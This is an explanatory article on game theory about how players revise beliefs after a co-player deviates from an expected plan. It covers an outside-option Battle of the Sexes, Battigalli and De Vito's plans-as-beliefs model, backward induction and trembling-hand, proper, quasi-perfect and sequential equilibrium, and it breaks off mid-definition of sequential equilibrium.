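# Beliefs about what a co-player will do next after it has deviated from its expected plan

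## Why does a deviation leave a player's beliefs open?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Players may be people, firms or computer programs. When they move in turn, a player sees some of what its co-players have done before it chooses, and it uses this to predict what they will do next. A common way to predict is to assume that a co-player has a plan, which specifies what it will do first and what it will do later depending on what happens.

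When a co-player makes a move that was not in her expected plan, the player must still forecast her next moves. The player could treat the move as an accident and expect her to follow the rest of the plan. Or the player could conclude that she had a different plan all along, or that she is a different sort of player than expected. Game theorists have developed each of these ideas, and they can lead to different predictions in the same game.

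### Ann, Bob and the outside option

A standard example is the Battle of the Sexes with an Outside Option, here with the payoffs from the textbook *Sequential Games* (2026). Ann moves first. She can stay Out, which ends the game, or go In, and Bob sees her choice. If she goes In, Ann chooses C or M at the same time as Bob chooses c or m. In *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, Battigalli and De Vito (2021) let the letters stand for a Chopin concert and a Mozart concert. Ann prefers Chopin and Bob prefers Mozart, but going to either concert alone is worth nothing to them. Each cell below gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

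| Ann's moves | Bob chooses c | Bob chooses m |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In, then C | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In, then M | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both players know all of this. A player who is unsure what will happen picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by how likely the player thinks each one is.

A history is the sequence of moves up to some point in the game. In this game, somebody still has a choice to make at two histories, the start and the one after In. A strategy is a plan that names an action for every history at which the player may have to choose, even histories that the plan itself would prevent. Ann therefore has four strategies. Two of them begin with Out, and they differ in whether she would have chosen C or M had she gone In.

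To decide whether to stay at home, Ann needs to work out which concert she would attend if she went out. Suppose she thinks Bob will choose c with probability q. After In, C would be worth 3q to her and M would be worth 1 − q, so C is better whenever q is above 1/4. Going In is worth the larger of those two numbers, which exceeds the sure 2 from staying Out only when q is above 2/3. Ann therefore stays Out both if she puts q at 1/2 and if she is certain that Bob will choose m, but if she found herself In, she would choose C in the first case and M in the second.

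A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by switching while the others keep to theirs. Leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise, this game has three. In one, Ann goes In and chooses C, and Bob chooses c. In the other two, Ann stays Out and Bob would choose m; they differ only in whether Ann plans to choose M or C if she goes In. Planning C would be a bad choice if she did go In, because she would expect Bob to choose Mozart and would get 0 instead of the 1 that M would give her. The combination is still a Nash equilibrium because a bad choice at a history that never occurs does not lower her payoff.

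Reinhard Selten's notion of subgame perfect equilibrium, from 1965, removes such cases. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every history onward, whether or not play ever gets there. Two equilibria without randomising pass the test:

- Ann goes In and chooses C, and Bob chooses c. The payoffs are 3 and 1.
- Ann stays Out, planning M, and Bob plans m. The payoffs are 2 and 2.

A history is on the path of play if it occurs when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies, and off-path otherwise. In the Out equilibrium, the history after In is off-path, but the equilibrium depends on what the players expect to happen there. Ann stays Out because she expects Bob to play m, and Bob plans m because he expects Ann to play M. If he stopped expecting M, she would lose her reason for staying Out.

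### Where Bayes' rule stops

Now suppose that Bob expects the Out equilibrium and Ann goes In.

People ordinarily update beliefs on new information using Bayes' rule. The probability of C given In equals the probability of "In and then C" divided by the probability of In. Suppose first that Bob was slightly unsure beforehand, and gave 95 per cent to Out, 4 per cent to In followed by C, and 1 per cent to In followed by M. When he sees In, he rules out Out and rescales the rest, so C now has probability 0.04/0.05, or 80 per cent. If he had instead given 1 per cent to In followed by C and 4 per cent to In followed by M, C would now have probability 20 per cent. In both cases, his earlier beliefs determine the new probability.

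In the Out equilibrium, Bob assigns In probability zero. "In and then C" therefore has probability zero too, so the formula for the probability of C given In gives 0/0. Any probability of C after In, from 0 to 1, is compatible with what he believed before.

One might suspect an artefact of exact zeros, which a sensible person would never assign. But the zero comes with the equilibrium: Ann's strategy involves no randomising, Bob's belief about it is correct, and a correct belief about a definite plan leaves no probability for anything else. Nor do small positive numbers help as much as one would hope. The two slightly unsure Bobs agreed almost completely before Ann moved, and a difference of three percentage points, of no practical interest until then, sent them to opposite conclusions. (Trembles, small chances of an unintended action, are a way of supplying such numbers by assumption.)

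Bob does learn something from the surprise. Ann's behaviour no longer fits any strategy that begins with Out, so he has to drop those strategies as descriptions of what she does. Whether he must also drop them as descriptions of what she *planned* depends on whether people can fail to do what they planned. Battigalli and De Vito's model separates a player's behaviour at each history from her plan, which they represent as her beliefs about her own behaviour. They point out that most formal models of players' reasoning merge the two. In a merged model, nobody can interpret a surprising move as a departure from the plan, which rules out one of the main answers to the question.

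### Updating, revising and beliefs held in reserve

*Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2022) distinguishes between updating and revising a belief. A player *updates* a belief after observing something to which she had given positive probability. She *revises* it when she finds her co-players following strategies to which she had given zero probability, and she then has to form a new belief that at least fits what she has seen. She can calculate an updated belief, but to revise one she needs some further idea about why the surprise happened.

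Theorists do not usually wait for the surprise and then let the player improvise. They specify in advance what she would believe at every history, including those she is certain will never occur. The standard device is a conditional probability system, which goes back to work by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi in 1955. It is a list of beliefs about the co-players' strategies, one for each history, under two conditions:

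1. At history h, the player gives probability one to strategies that could have led to h.
2. If at h she gives a later history h′ positive probability, her belief at h′ follows from her belief at h by Bayes' rule. In symbols, μ(s | h′) = μ(s | h) / μ(h′ | h) whenever μ(h′ | h) > 0, where s is a strategy that could lead to h′ and μ(h′ | h) is the probability, at h, that the co-players' strategies allow h′.

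Bob's list has two entries. At the start he is certain of Out, and after In he gives C some probability p. The second condition would tie p to his opening belief if he had given In a positive probability. He gave it zero, so every p from 0 to 1 yields a valid conditional probability system. In a longer game, Bob would update his new belief by Bayes' rule until something happened that he had given probability zero.

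Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, describe a closely related construction in which players have an ordered set of theories about how the game will go, and move to the next theory whenever they see something the current one gave probability zero. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022) study a decision maker who similarly goes down a ranking of beliefs until one is consistent with the surprise, then applies Bayes' rule to it. They prove that this procedure is behaviourally equivalent to a conditional probability system. For example, two different Bobs might both start with the theory "Ann stays Out", and so agree until Ann goes In. One Bob's next theory might be "Ann goes In and chooses C", while the other's might be "Ann goes In by accident and chooses M".

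The device guarantees that Bob has a belief after In, but it leaves the content of that belief to whoever writes the list. Stricter rules about how beliefs at different histories must fit together do not seem to settle that content, and two people whose beliefs are fully coherent can still disagree about what Ann will do next. Battigalli and colleagues compare three standards. Under the loosest, a player's view of her co-player may vary with her own earlier move, even though that move revealed nothing about him. The second, a conditional probability system, forbids this, and the strictest adds further requirements. The choice among the three does not change which behaviour strategic reasoning allows, at least when the analyst adds no outside restrictions on beliefs.

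### Three readings of In

If Bob gives C probability p after In, his expected payoff is p from c and 3(1 − p) from m, so he should choose c only if p is above 3/4. If he guesses wrong, both players get 0.

Bob might think Ann played In by mistake. She meant to stay Out, so the mistake is no evidence about what she will do now. He then still expects her to follow the rest of her plan, so p is 0 and he chooses m. Subgame perfect equilibrium assumes this forecast, since it requires m to be Bob's best reply to the M in Ann's plan even after she has broken the first half of it. The equilibrium concept that Merotto and Wolitzky propose assumes it too. After an event of probability zero, players can form any common belief about what has happened so far, including that several past deviations had a shared cause, but they always expect equilibrium play from that point on. This freedom makes no difference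 in Ann and Bob's game, because Bob has seen everything that has happened so far and is uncertain only about the next move.

If Bob treats In as a slip, he chooses the concert he thought Ann had planned to choose, which is not always m. For example, if he thought she had the plan of the Ann with q at one half, who stays Out but would choose C, he would choose Chopin.

Bob might instead think she chose In deliberately, as part of a different plan from the one he expected her to follow. That plan is most naturally In followed by C, because no other plan that starts with In could give her more than the 2 she turned down. Then p is 1 and Bob chooses c.

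Or he might decide that he was wrong about what Ann is like. Game theorists call a player's hidden characteristics, such as her goals, beliefs or tendency to make errors, her *type*. Bob's best reply then depends on which type he thinks she is. If she goes In and then picks a concert by tossing a coin, p is 1/2, m is worth 1.5 to him and c is worth 0.5, so he goes to Mozart. If she is devoted to Chopin and would go even without him, he should choose c. If she secretly prefers hearing Mozart with Bob to staying at home, he should again choose m, this time because she went In on purpose.

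As the last case shows, a deviation can be both deliberate and a sign of an unexpected type. Battigalli and De Vito give an example from a longer game, where Bob concludes from Ann's surprising move that she is a "simpleton" with naively optimistic beliefs about him. He still regards her move as intentional, and as sensible given those beliefs.

If Bob is unsure which reading is right, he has to weigh them. Suppose he thinks it 70 per cent likely that Ann is aiming for C and 30 per cent likely that she slipped and still plans M. He should then choose m, because being right about Mozart gives him three times the payoff.

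Before she moves, Ann has to predict how Bob will interpret In, whether or not his interpretation is correct. If she expects him to treat In as a slip from a plan that ends in M, the most she can get by going In is 1, so she stays Out. If she expects him to see it as a deliberate step towards C, going In gives her 3. If Bob is drawn from a population in which some would see In as a slip and others as deliberate, she should go In only when more than two thirds would see it as deliberate.

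Assuming that both players are rational does not by itself determine what a player believes after a deviation. *Sequential Games* works out what the players can do in this game if they are rational and, at the start, believe each other to be rational, believe that the other believes it, and so on, with no restriction on how they revise their beliefs after a surprise. Ann may stay Out or go In and choose C, and Bob may choose either concert. These assumptions rule out only Ann going In and choosing M.

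## What does it mean to keep believing in the plan?

Battigalli and De Vito distinguish what a player plans from what the player does. This lets them state exactly what someone believes if they still trust a co-player who has deviated, and work out what follows when everyone reasons that way.

### Plans as beliefs about oneself

In the model, a state of the world describes each player by a pair (s, t). The behaviour s lists the action the player would actually take at every history. The type t describes only her way of thinking, since everyone already knows the payoffs. It contains her beliefs, at each history, about what her co-players would do, how they think, and what she herself would do.

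Ann's plan is the part of her beliefs that concerns her own actions. At each history h, she assigns probability π(a | h) to taking action a, and these probabilities together make up her plan. If they are all 0 or 1, the plan looks just like an ordinary strategy.

Ann's plan can be called a belief because she needs to forecast her own later choices as much as Bob's.

Any behaviour can occur with any type. For example, Ann may plan to stay Out, and to choose M if she ever finds herself In, but actually go In and choose C. With the same plan, she may instead go In and then choose M, returning to the plan after breaking it at the start.

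Three definitions build on this:

- Ann *plans optimally* if π(a | h) > 0 only for actions a that maximise her expected payoff at h, given her beliefs about Bob and her forecast of her own later moves. This must hold at every history, including those her plan would prevent.
- Ann is *consistent from h onward* if π(s(h′) | h′) = 1 at h and at every later history h′. In words, from h on she does what she plans. Call this event C(h).
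- Ann is *rational* if she plans optimally and is consistent from the start of the game.

An Ann who thinks flawlessly and then slips therefore counts as irrational.

Optimal planning also requires that Ann's own moves do not change her view of Bob. Suppose she gives Chopin an 80 per cent chance now but would give it only 20 per cent after going In, although she would have learned nothing about him. She foresees that she would then choose M, so she stays Out. Yet by her current beliefs, going In and then choosing C is worth 2.4, more than the 2 she gets from staying Out. No plan is best for her both before and after the move, and Battigalli and De Vito exclude types like this.

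### A belief that no move can refute

Let μ(E | h) be the probability that a player assigns at history h to a claim E about her co-players' behaviour or thinking. She *fully believes* E if μ(E | h) = 1 at every history h, even those she was certain would never occur. She *believes in continuation consistency* if μ(C(h) | h) = 1 at every history h, where C(h) now refers to her co-players.

In the second formula, the event that the player believes depends on the history. At the start of the game, she believes that her co-players will follow their plans throughout. After a deviation at some later history h, she believes only that they will follow their plans from h on. Battigalli and De Vito remark that such a player may "stubbornly neglect the past", much as in Reinhard Selten's story of the trembling hand.

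A player cannot fully believe a claim that some history contradicts. Bob cannot fully believe that Ann will choose Out, because he would know this was false if she chose In. He also cannot always fully believe that she is rational, because she might make a move that no optimal plan contains.

Claims about how Ann thinks are different, because no move she makes can refute them. When Bob reaches a history, he can rule out every behaviour that would not have led there, but he cannot rule out any type, because each type can occur with each behaviour. So he can be certain throughout that Ann plans optimally, and put any move that looks foolish down to a failure to carry out her plan. He can also stay certain that she believes in continuation consistency, which is another claim about her thinking.

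Separating a player's plan from its behaviour answers an old criticism of backward induction. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, reports the criticism that such theories seem to make rationality common knowledge at points rational players would never reach, an apparent contradiction. If plan and behaviour are separate, players at such a point can agree that somebody failed to act as planned and still agree that everybody plans well. But if any move is compatible with the belief that everybody plans well, then the moves players observe are no evidence for that belief.

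### A game of four moves

Battigalli and De Vito illustrate the assumption with a game from a 1992 paper by Philip Reny. Ann and Bob take turns, starting with Ann, and each moves at most twice. At each turn the mover can leave, which ends the game, or stay. If both keep staying, the game ends after Bob's second turn.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves at move 1 | 2 | does not affect his choices |
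| Bob leaves at move 2 | 0 | middle |
| Ann leaves at move 3 | 1 | low |
| Bob leaves at move 4 | 0 | high |
| Bob stays at move 4 | 3 | less than if he leaves at move 4 |

Only the order of Bob's payoffs matters for the argument. Backward induction starts from the last move, where Bob prefers to leave. At move 3, Ann therefore expects 0 from staying and 1 from leaving, so she leaves. At move 2, Bob expects her to leave next, which is worse for him than leaving now, so he leaves. At move 1, Ann expects 0 from staying and 2 from leaving, so she leaves. Both players plan to leave whenever they have the chance.

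Now suppose that Ann stays at move 1. If Bob still expects her to leave at move 3, he should leave immediately. If he thinks that she stayed because she hopes for the 3, he should expect her to stay at move 3 as well. Then his best course is to stay now and leave at move 4. (This is the game in which Bob might take Ann for a naively optimistic "simpleton".)

How Bob interprets Ann's unexpected move matters because Ann will move again. In a game where a leader moves once and a follower then replies, the follower has no later move to predict. Battigalli (2026), in *Rationalizability in Multistage games*, notes that in such games three theories of how players handle surprises give the same answer.

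### The theorem and its proof

Battigalli and De Vito's main theorem covers finite games of *perfect information*, in which only one player moves at a time and everyone sees every move. It also requires that the game have no *relevant ties*, which means that for any two endings, the player who moves at the last history they share must get different payoffs from the two endings. Ann gets 0 in two endings of the four-move game, but this tie is not relevant because Bob's choice at move 2 separates them.

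The theorem assumes the following about the players:

1. They plan optimally.
2. They believe in continuation consistency.
3. They have common full belief in both of these. Everyone fully believes them of the others, fully believes that the others fully believe them, and so on.

It follows that every player has the backward-induction plan and, whatever has happened so far, expects everyone to follow that plan from then on. If the players also do what they plan, they play the backward-induction path.

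In symbols, let OP and BCC be the events that everyone plans optimally and that everyone believes in continuation consistency. Let BIP be the event that everyone has the backward-induction plan. Write Bⁿ(E) for n layers of "everyone fully believes that" placed in front of E, with B⁰(E) being E itself. The theorem is then

⋂ₙ Bⁿ(OP ∩ BCC) ⊆ ⋂ₙ Bⁿ(BIP).

The proof is by induction on the maximum number of moves left. With one move left, the mover has no later moves to predict. She plans to take her best action, which is unique because there are no relevant ties.

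For a longer remainder, assume the result holds for all shorter ones. The player about to move fully believes that her co-players think as the theorem describes, so she believes that they *plan* the backward-induction moves at later histories. Since she believes in continuation consistency, she also believes that they will *make* those moves. Her own optimal plan is then the backward-induction plan too.

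In the four-move game, the argument runs as follows:

- At move 4, Bob plans to leave, simply because he plans optimally.
- At move 3, Ann believes that Bob plans to leave at move 4. He has just stayed at move 2, against his plan, but she expects him to follow it from now on. She plans to leave.
- At move 2, Bob has just seen Ann stay, against her plan. He still believes that she reasons as above and so plans to leave at move 3, and he expects her to do it. He plans to leave.
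- At move 1, Ann works all of this out and plans to leave.

The argument would fail at move 3 without belief in continuation consistency, because Ann could be certain that Bob plans to leave at the end and still expect him to slip again. In that case, she should stay.

The argument needs only finitely many layers of belief about belief. A game that lasts at most four moves needs three.

The assumptions can also all hold together in every finite game. If a game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which no player randomises, a simple way to satisfy them is to give each player a single type, who believes at every history that the players took the actions that led there and will follow the equilibrium from then on.

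### Finding the strategies round by round

Battigalli and De Vito extend the analysis to games in which players may move at the same time. There they use a procedure called *backwards rationalizability*, which deletes, round after round, the strategies that no acceptable beliefs could justify. It starts with every strategy. A strategy survives a round if the player could hold beliefs, one for each history, such that:

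1. the strategy is optimal from every history onward, given the belief held there; and
2. at each history h, the belief gives probability one to strategies of the co-players that agree, from h onward, with some strategy that survived the previous round.

Under the second condition, a surviving strategy predicts the rest of the game even if that strategy would never have led to h.

In the table, "stay–leave" means staying at one's first turn and leaving at one's second.

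| Round | Ann's surviving strategies | Bob's surviving strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all four | all four |
| 1 | leave–leave, leave–stay, stay–stay | leave–leave, stay–leave |
| 2 | leave–leave | leave–leave, stay–leave |
| 3 | leave–leave | leave–leave |

Round 1 eliminates Ann's stay–leave because it gives her at most 1, while leaving at once gives her 2. Her stay–stay survives this round because it would be a good choice if she thought Bob was more than two thirds likely to stay both times. Round 1 also eliminates both of Bob's strategies that end with staying at move 4.

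In round 2, Ann must believe that Bob would leave at move 4. Staying at move 3 would then give her 0 and leaving would give her 1, so her only surviving plan is leave–leave. None of Bob's plans is eliminated, because two of Ann's plans that survived round 1 have her staying at move 3 and one has her leaving.

In round 3, Ann's only remaining strategy is to leave at once, so Bob would never reach move 2 if she followed it. He still needs a belief about what she would do next if he did reach it. Under condition 2, he expects her to follow the rest of leave–leave and leave at move 3, so he leaves at move 2.

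From what he has seen and what he expects, Bob now believes that Ann's behaviour is stay–leave. Round 1 deleted that strategy because no optimal planner would choose it. Bob can believe Ann will behave this way only because he does not believe that she planned to.

Battigalli and De Vito prove that only backwards rationalizable behaviour can occur if players do what they plan, the first two assumptions hold, and there is common full belief in those two assumptions. If the model also includes every possible type, all backwards rationalizable behaviour can occur.

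Antonio Penta proposed a procedure that works backwards from the end of the game. After each history that leaves only one stage, it treats that stage as a separate game and repeatedly deletes the actions that are not best replies to any belief about the others' surviving actions. It then moves one stage earlier, keeps only the continuations that survived, and deletes again. In games of perfect information without relevant ties, this is ordinary backward induction.

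In *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, Catonini and Penta (2024) prove that the backwards procedure and backwards rationalizability give the same answer, and that the predictions for play after any history are the same as if the game had started there. A player who reasons this way can work out what might happen next without knowing how the game got there, including how many times the co-player has deviated.

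Their version also allows players to be unsure of each other's payoffs. A surprised player may then conclude anything about what her co-player wants, as long as she expects later play to be consistent with the earlier rounds of deletion.

### Other ways to set the past aside

Other theorists had reached similar conclusions without treating plans as beliefs. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea, 2010) uses a condition called *common belief in future rationality*. Under this condition, at every point where a player may have to choose, she believes that her co-players choose rationally now and later. She also believes that they always believe this of their own co-players, and so on.

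The condition does not require past choices to have been optimal. In the four-move game, after Ann surprises Bob by staying at move 1, he may believe that her strategy is stay–leave, as long as leaving is optimal for her at move 3. He does not have to explain why she stayed.

Perea's model does not separate plan from behaviour, so it cannot represent the surprise as a failure to carry out a plan. According to Battigalli and De Vito, Perea mentioned the idea of mistakes only informally, and their own framework makes it precise. This difference does not change the outcome of the four-move game, since Ann leaves at once and Bob would leave at move 2 under either account. But Perea's condition does not determine what Ann would have planned for move 3 if she leaves at once, because her strategy never reaches that move.

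In "Keep 'Hoping' for Rationality" (2009), Baltag, Smets and Zvesper use a logic of changing beliefs. They call a player *dynamically rational* at a given stage if her choices make sense given what she believes and knows then. Her earlier irrational choices don't count against this, so others can see her make a foolish move and still believe in her rationality. For a large class of perfect-information games, they derive backward induction from dynamic rationality together with common knowledge that everyone has a "stable" belief in it, meaning one that lasts throughout the play.

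Battigalli and De Vito consider the approach of Baltag and colleagues close in spirit to their own, but the two groups explain an unexpected move differently. Baltag and colleagues hold that Ann chose badly at move 1 and may choose well from now on, while Battigalli and De Vito hold that she planned well all along and her behaviour departed from the plan. Under either explanation, Bob leaves at move 2.

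A real Bob might find one explanation more likely than the other. If Ann stayed because she pressed the wrong button, her reasoning at move 3 should be as good as ever, but if she misjudged the game, she may well misjudge it again.

### When players move at the same time

In the Battle of the Sexes with an Outside Option, backwards rationalizability deletes only one strategy, In followed by M. Bob may still expect either C or M after In, because In–C and Out–C continue with C and Out–M continues with M. Belief in continuation consistency therefore allows the same behaviour here as letting players revise their beliefs freely after a surprise.

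This is partly because, once Ann is In, either concert can make sense for each player, depending on what they expect the other to choose. Working backwards therefore gives no single forecast.

Simultaneous moves do not always have this effect. In one of Perea's examples, player 1 can either end the game immediately with a payoff of 3 or continue to a stage where both players choose at once. Player 2 has three actions in that stage, one of which she would never rationally choose. If player 1 unexpectedly continues, player 2 still believes that he does not expect her to choose that action. She can work out from this what he will do and how she should respond.

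In the concert game, Bob may also change his mind about what Ann's plan is. Belief in continuation consistency requires only that he expect her to follow her plan from now on. After she plays In, he can therefore believe either that she slipped from Out–M or that she had planned In–C all along.

Catonini and Penta conclude from this that when players do not start from an equilibrium, backward-induction reasoning leaves open whether a surprising move was a mistake or a deliberate choice. Within an equilibrium, it is natural for a player to keep her earlier beliefs about a co-player, but Catonini and Penta argue that this is an extra assumption that does not follow from separating plans from moves.

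To "keep believing in the plan" can therefore mean believing that Ann will carry out whatever plan she has, or also believing that she still has the plan one expected. Someone who predicts with a subgame perfect equilibrium assumes both. The two meanings coincide in the four-move game because the theorem's assumptions leave only one plan that Bob could think Ann has.

### Does Bob have good reason to believe it?

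The theorem shows what follows if players believe in continuation consistency, but not that this belief is true, even in the situations the theorem covers. Its conclusion about plans and beliefs holds whether or not the players actually do what they plan. If Ann plans to leave at every turn but actually stays at every turn, she and Bob can still satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions about how they think. After her first move, Bob is then wrongly certain that she will leave at move 3.

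Because of this mistake, he leaves at move 2 with his middle payoff. Had he stayed, she would have stayed again, and he could have left at move 4 with his high payoff. If his three payoffs are evenly spaced, he should stay whenever he thinks she is more than 50 per cent likely to stay at move 3.

Ann's choice at move 3 is more sensitive to what she believes about Bob. Staying gives her 3 if Bob also stays at move 4, so she should stay if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that he will. By then she has seen him stay once against his plan. The backward-induction choices in this game do not require certainty, but each player must think a second slip is fairly unlikely just after seeing a first. The theorem does not show how likely a second slip is, because the model does not explain why people slip.

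A player who has deviated may have no plan left to follow. Battigalli and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning. A player who folds back works from her last possible move to her first, so she decides what she would do even at points she then plans to avoid. A player who plans forward compares whole courses of action. If she decides to leave at once, she need not think about what she would do at move 3.

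Battigalli and De Vito's definition of optimal planning requires folding back, so Ann always has a plan for move 3. If she planned forward instead, she would have to form that plan after her slip. To predict her move, Bob would then have to trust her to reason well about a situation she had not prepared for.

Battigalli and De Vito conjecture that the predictions would stay the same if players could not foresee how they would revise their beliefs and instead made a new plan whenever something surprised them. If they are right, Bob can rely on Ann to work out a good plan when she needs one, even if she did not have it when the game began.

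Watching people play the game may not show how they interpret deviations. Battigalli proved in the 1997 paper that in perfect-information games without relevant ties, players who look for a rational purpose behind each surprise reach the same outcome as players who use backward induction. In the four-move game, Ann leaves at move 1 under either view. Bob's choice at move 2 would depend on his view, but the difference would show only if Ann slipped or an experimenter asked him what he would do there.

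## How do trembling-hand refinements justify ignoring a deviation?

Belief in continuation consistency means that Bob still expects Ann to follow the rest of her plan after she deviates from it, but it does not explain why she deviated. Reinhard Selten's 1975 explanation was that players occasionally do something they did not intend, and that a slip at one decision does not make a slip at the next more likely.

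### Selten's perturbed games

Subgame perfect equilibrium, Selten's earlier idea, checks strategies only from histories at which everyone knows what has happened so far. Many games have few such histories, because players often move without seeing each other's choices. The histories that a player cannot tell apart on her turn form an *information set*.

In an example from van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), the check rules nothing out. Player 1 picks Stop, t or b, and player 2 picks l or r at the same time. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

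| Player 1 | Player 2 picks l | Player 2 picks r |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| t | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| b | 0, 1 | 0, x |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 stops and player 2 picks r. If x is 0, r is worse than l for player 2 whenever player 1 doesn't stop, so player 1 is stopping to avoid a choice that player 2 would have no reason to make. Subgame perfection allows this equilibrium because the only subgame is the whole game.

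Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, dealt with such cases by giving every history some chance of occurring. The construction has four steps:

1. At each information set h, the player suffers a moment of "insanity" with a small probability ε(h), whatever she intended to do there.
2. In that moment, some unspecified psychological mechanism picks the action. It picks each available action c with a positive probability σ(c).
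3. A player who intends to take action c with probability s(c) therefore takes it with probability (1 − ε(h))·s(c) + ε(h)·σ(c). The players choose their intentions so that each is optimal given everybody's possible mistakes. This is an equilibrium of the *perturbed game*.
4. A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* is the limit of such equilibria along some sequence of perturbed games in which all the ε(h) shrink to zero.

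A strategy is *completely mixed* if it gives every action a positive probability. When everyone uses such strategies, every history has positive probability, so Bayes' rule never gives 0/0. In the example, player 2 must now consider that player 1 may have slipped into t or b. Since l is better in both cases, player 2 picks l, and player 1 then does best with t.

Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium if players never forget what they knew or did. Every perfect equilibrium is also subgame perfect. An equilibrium counts as perfect if at least one suitable sequence of trembles supports it, so a theorist defending it can choose the error rates.

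### A separate agent at each decision

Selten also replaced each player with a team of agents, one for each information set, who all have that player's payoffs. One agent chooses between Out and In for Ann, and another picks the concert. Selten called this representation the *agent normal form*. He assumed that agents' mistakes are independent, even when the agents belong to the same player.

The example shows why one might want this. Let x be 2, and let player 2 learn if player 1 does not stop. After that, t is better than b for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 should expect t and pick l. But if players tremble over whole strategies instead of single moves, the mistaken strategy "carry on and pick b" may be more likely than "carry on and pick t", in which case player 2 prefers r, and player 1 stops. Here player 2 expects a player who has slipped once to do something foolish next.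 With separate agents, player 2 cannot expect this, because the agent who picks between t and b intends t and almost always succeeds.

### What Bob concludes from In

In the concert game, the same assumption leads Bob to expect Ann to follow the rest of her plan even after she deviates from it. Suppose Ann plans to stay Out and to choose M if she is ever In, and each choice independently goes wrong with probability ε. She goes In with probability ε, and she goes In and then chooses C with probability ε². The probability of C given In is therefore ε²/ε, or ε.

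For any realistic slip rate this is far below Bob's threshold of 3/4, so he chooses m. Ann's intentions are then optimal too, and the Out equilibrium is perfect.

The two error rates need not be equal. If Ann goes In by mistake with probability ε₁ and then chooses the wrong concert, C, with probability ε₂, the probability of C after In is ε₁ε₂/ε₁ = ε₂. Because ε₁ cancels, Bob learns nothing from In about what Ann will do next, however unlikely In was. His reply is therefore the same for all sufficiently small independent error rates.

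Now add one more possibility. With probability δ, Ann follows the whole plan "In, then C" from the start. Otherwise she means to play Out and M, and slips as before. She can now reach C by following the other plan or by slipping twice, so

P(C | In) = [δ + (1 − δ)ε²] / [δ + (1 − δ)ε].

When δ and ε are small, this is about δ/(δ + ε), which exceeds 3/4 once δ is more than about 3ε. The approximation does not hold when δ is far smaller than ε, but both it and the exact value are then close to zero.

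| Chance of a slip, ε | Chance of the plan "In, then C", δ | Probability of C after In | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 | 80% | c |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 in 1,000,000 | 80% | c |

In the last row, Ann plays In only about five times in a million, and Bob still interprets In as the start of "In, then C". Once he replies with c, Ann has no reason to stay Out, so the Out equilibrium no longer holds. In the four-move game with evenly spaced payoffs, where Bob's threshold is one half, a δ just above ε makes him stay.

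Bob can therefore safely ignore a deviation because Selten assumed that a player's errors are independent, not because slips are rare. Even a small chance of correlated errors overturns this conclusion if independent slips are rarer still, and the construction doesn't establish which of the two is rarer in practice. Selten did not specify the psychological mechanism behind slips, and moves that look like slips may have other causes, such as a player's wish to experiment.

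In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, Levine, Kreps and Fudenberg (1988) suggest that an analyst who can reject an outcome in one game, but not in games arbitrarily close to it, may have second thoughts about rejecting it. The concert game gives similar grounds for second thoughts about keeping the Out equilibrium, which may not survive in a very close game where Ann follows "In, then C" four times in a million.

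### Costly errors and one's own errors

Later refinements changed the assumed errors. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, introduced *proper equilibrium*, in which players make worse mistakes much less often than smaller ones. If one strategy gives a player less than a second strategy against the others' play, the first has at most ε times the probability of the second, where ε again shrinks to zero. The mistakes are over whole strategies, so proper equilibrium does not need separate agents. It also rules out the foolish forecast in the example with x equal to 2, because b is always a worse mistake than t.

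In the concert game, properness supports the Out equilibrium. If Bob chooses m, "In, then M" gives Ann 1 and "In, then C" gives her 0, so "In, then C" must be far rarer, which means δ must be much smaller than ε. But this ranking of mistakes assumes that Bob chooses m, and then helps justify that choice. If Bob chose c, "In, then C" would give Ann 3 and would not be a mistake.

John Harsanyi and Selten instead assumed that all mistakes are equally likely. If we apply this assumption to whole plans here, C and M are equally likely after In, and Bob still chooses m.

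A player may also worry about her own slips. Suppose Ann can get a payoff of 1 in two ways. She can hand the decision to Bob, who wants the same result, or keep it and make an easy choice later. In Selten's equilibrium, she may hand it over if she thinks she is more likely to slip later than Bob is. Yet keeping the decision and choosing correctly is never worse for her than handing it over, and is sometimes better.

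In Van Damme's *quasi-perfect equilibrium* (1984), each player allows for a small chance that the others will make mistakes but assumes that she will make none herself from now on. She therefore expects to follow her own plan even if she has just deviated from it.

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, think quasi-perfect equilibrium goes too far in letting players ignore their own future slips. In their example, a player can take her best payoff immediately or wait for a second chance to take it, when a slip would lose her all of it. Quasi-perfect equilibrium allows her to wait. Blume and Meier therefore have players consider their own future slips, but treat them as infinitely less likely than slips by others.

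These differences seldom affect what the theory predicts. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, combine their own proof with an earlier result to show that perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium coincide in generic games, meaning for all payoffs except coincidental ones. In these games, both also coincide with sequential equilibrium, the version that made beliefs explicit.

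### Beliefs about the past, strategies for the future

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made the players' beliefs part of the equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium is a pair (μ, s), known as an *assessment*. The strategies s cover every information set. The beliefs μ give, at each information set, a probability for each history that the player there cannot rule out. The pair must meet two conditions:

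- *Sequential rationality.* At every information set, the player's strategy is optimal for the rest of the game, given her beliefs there and given that the others follow s from then on.
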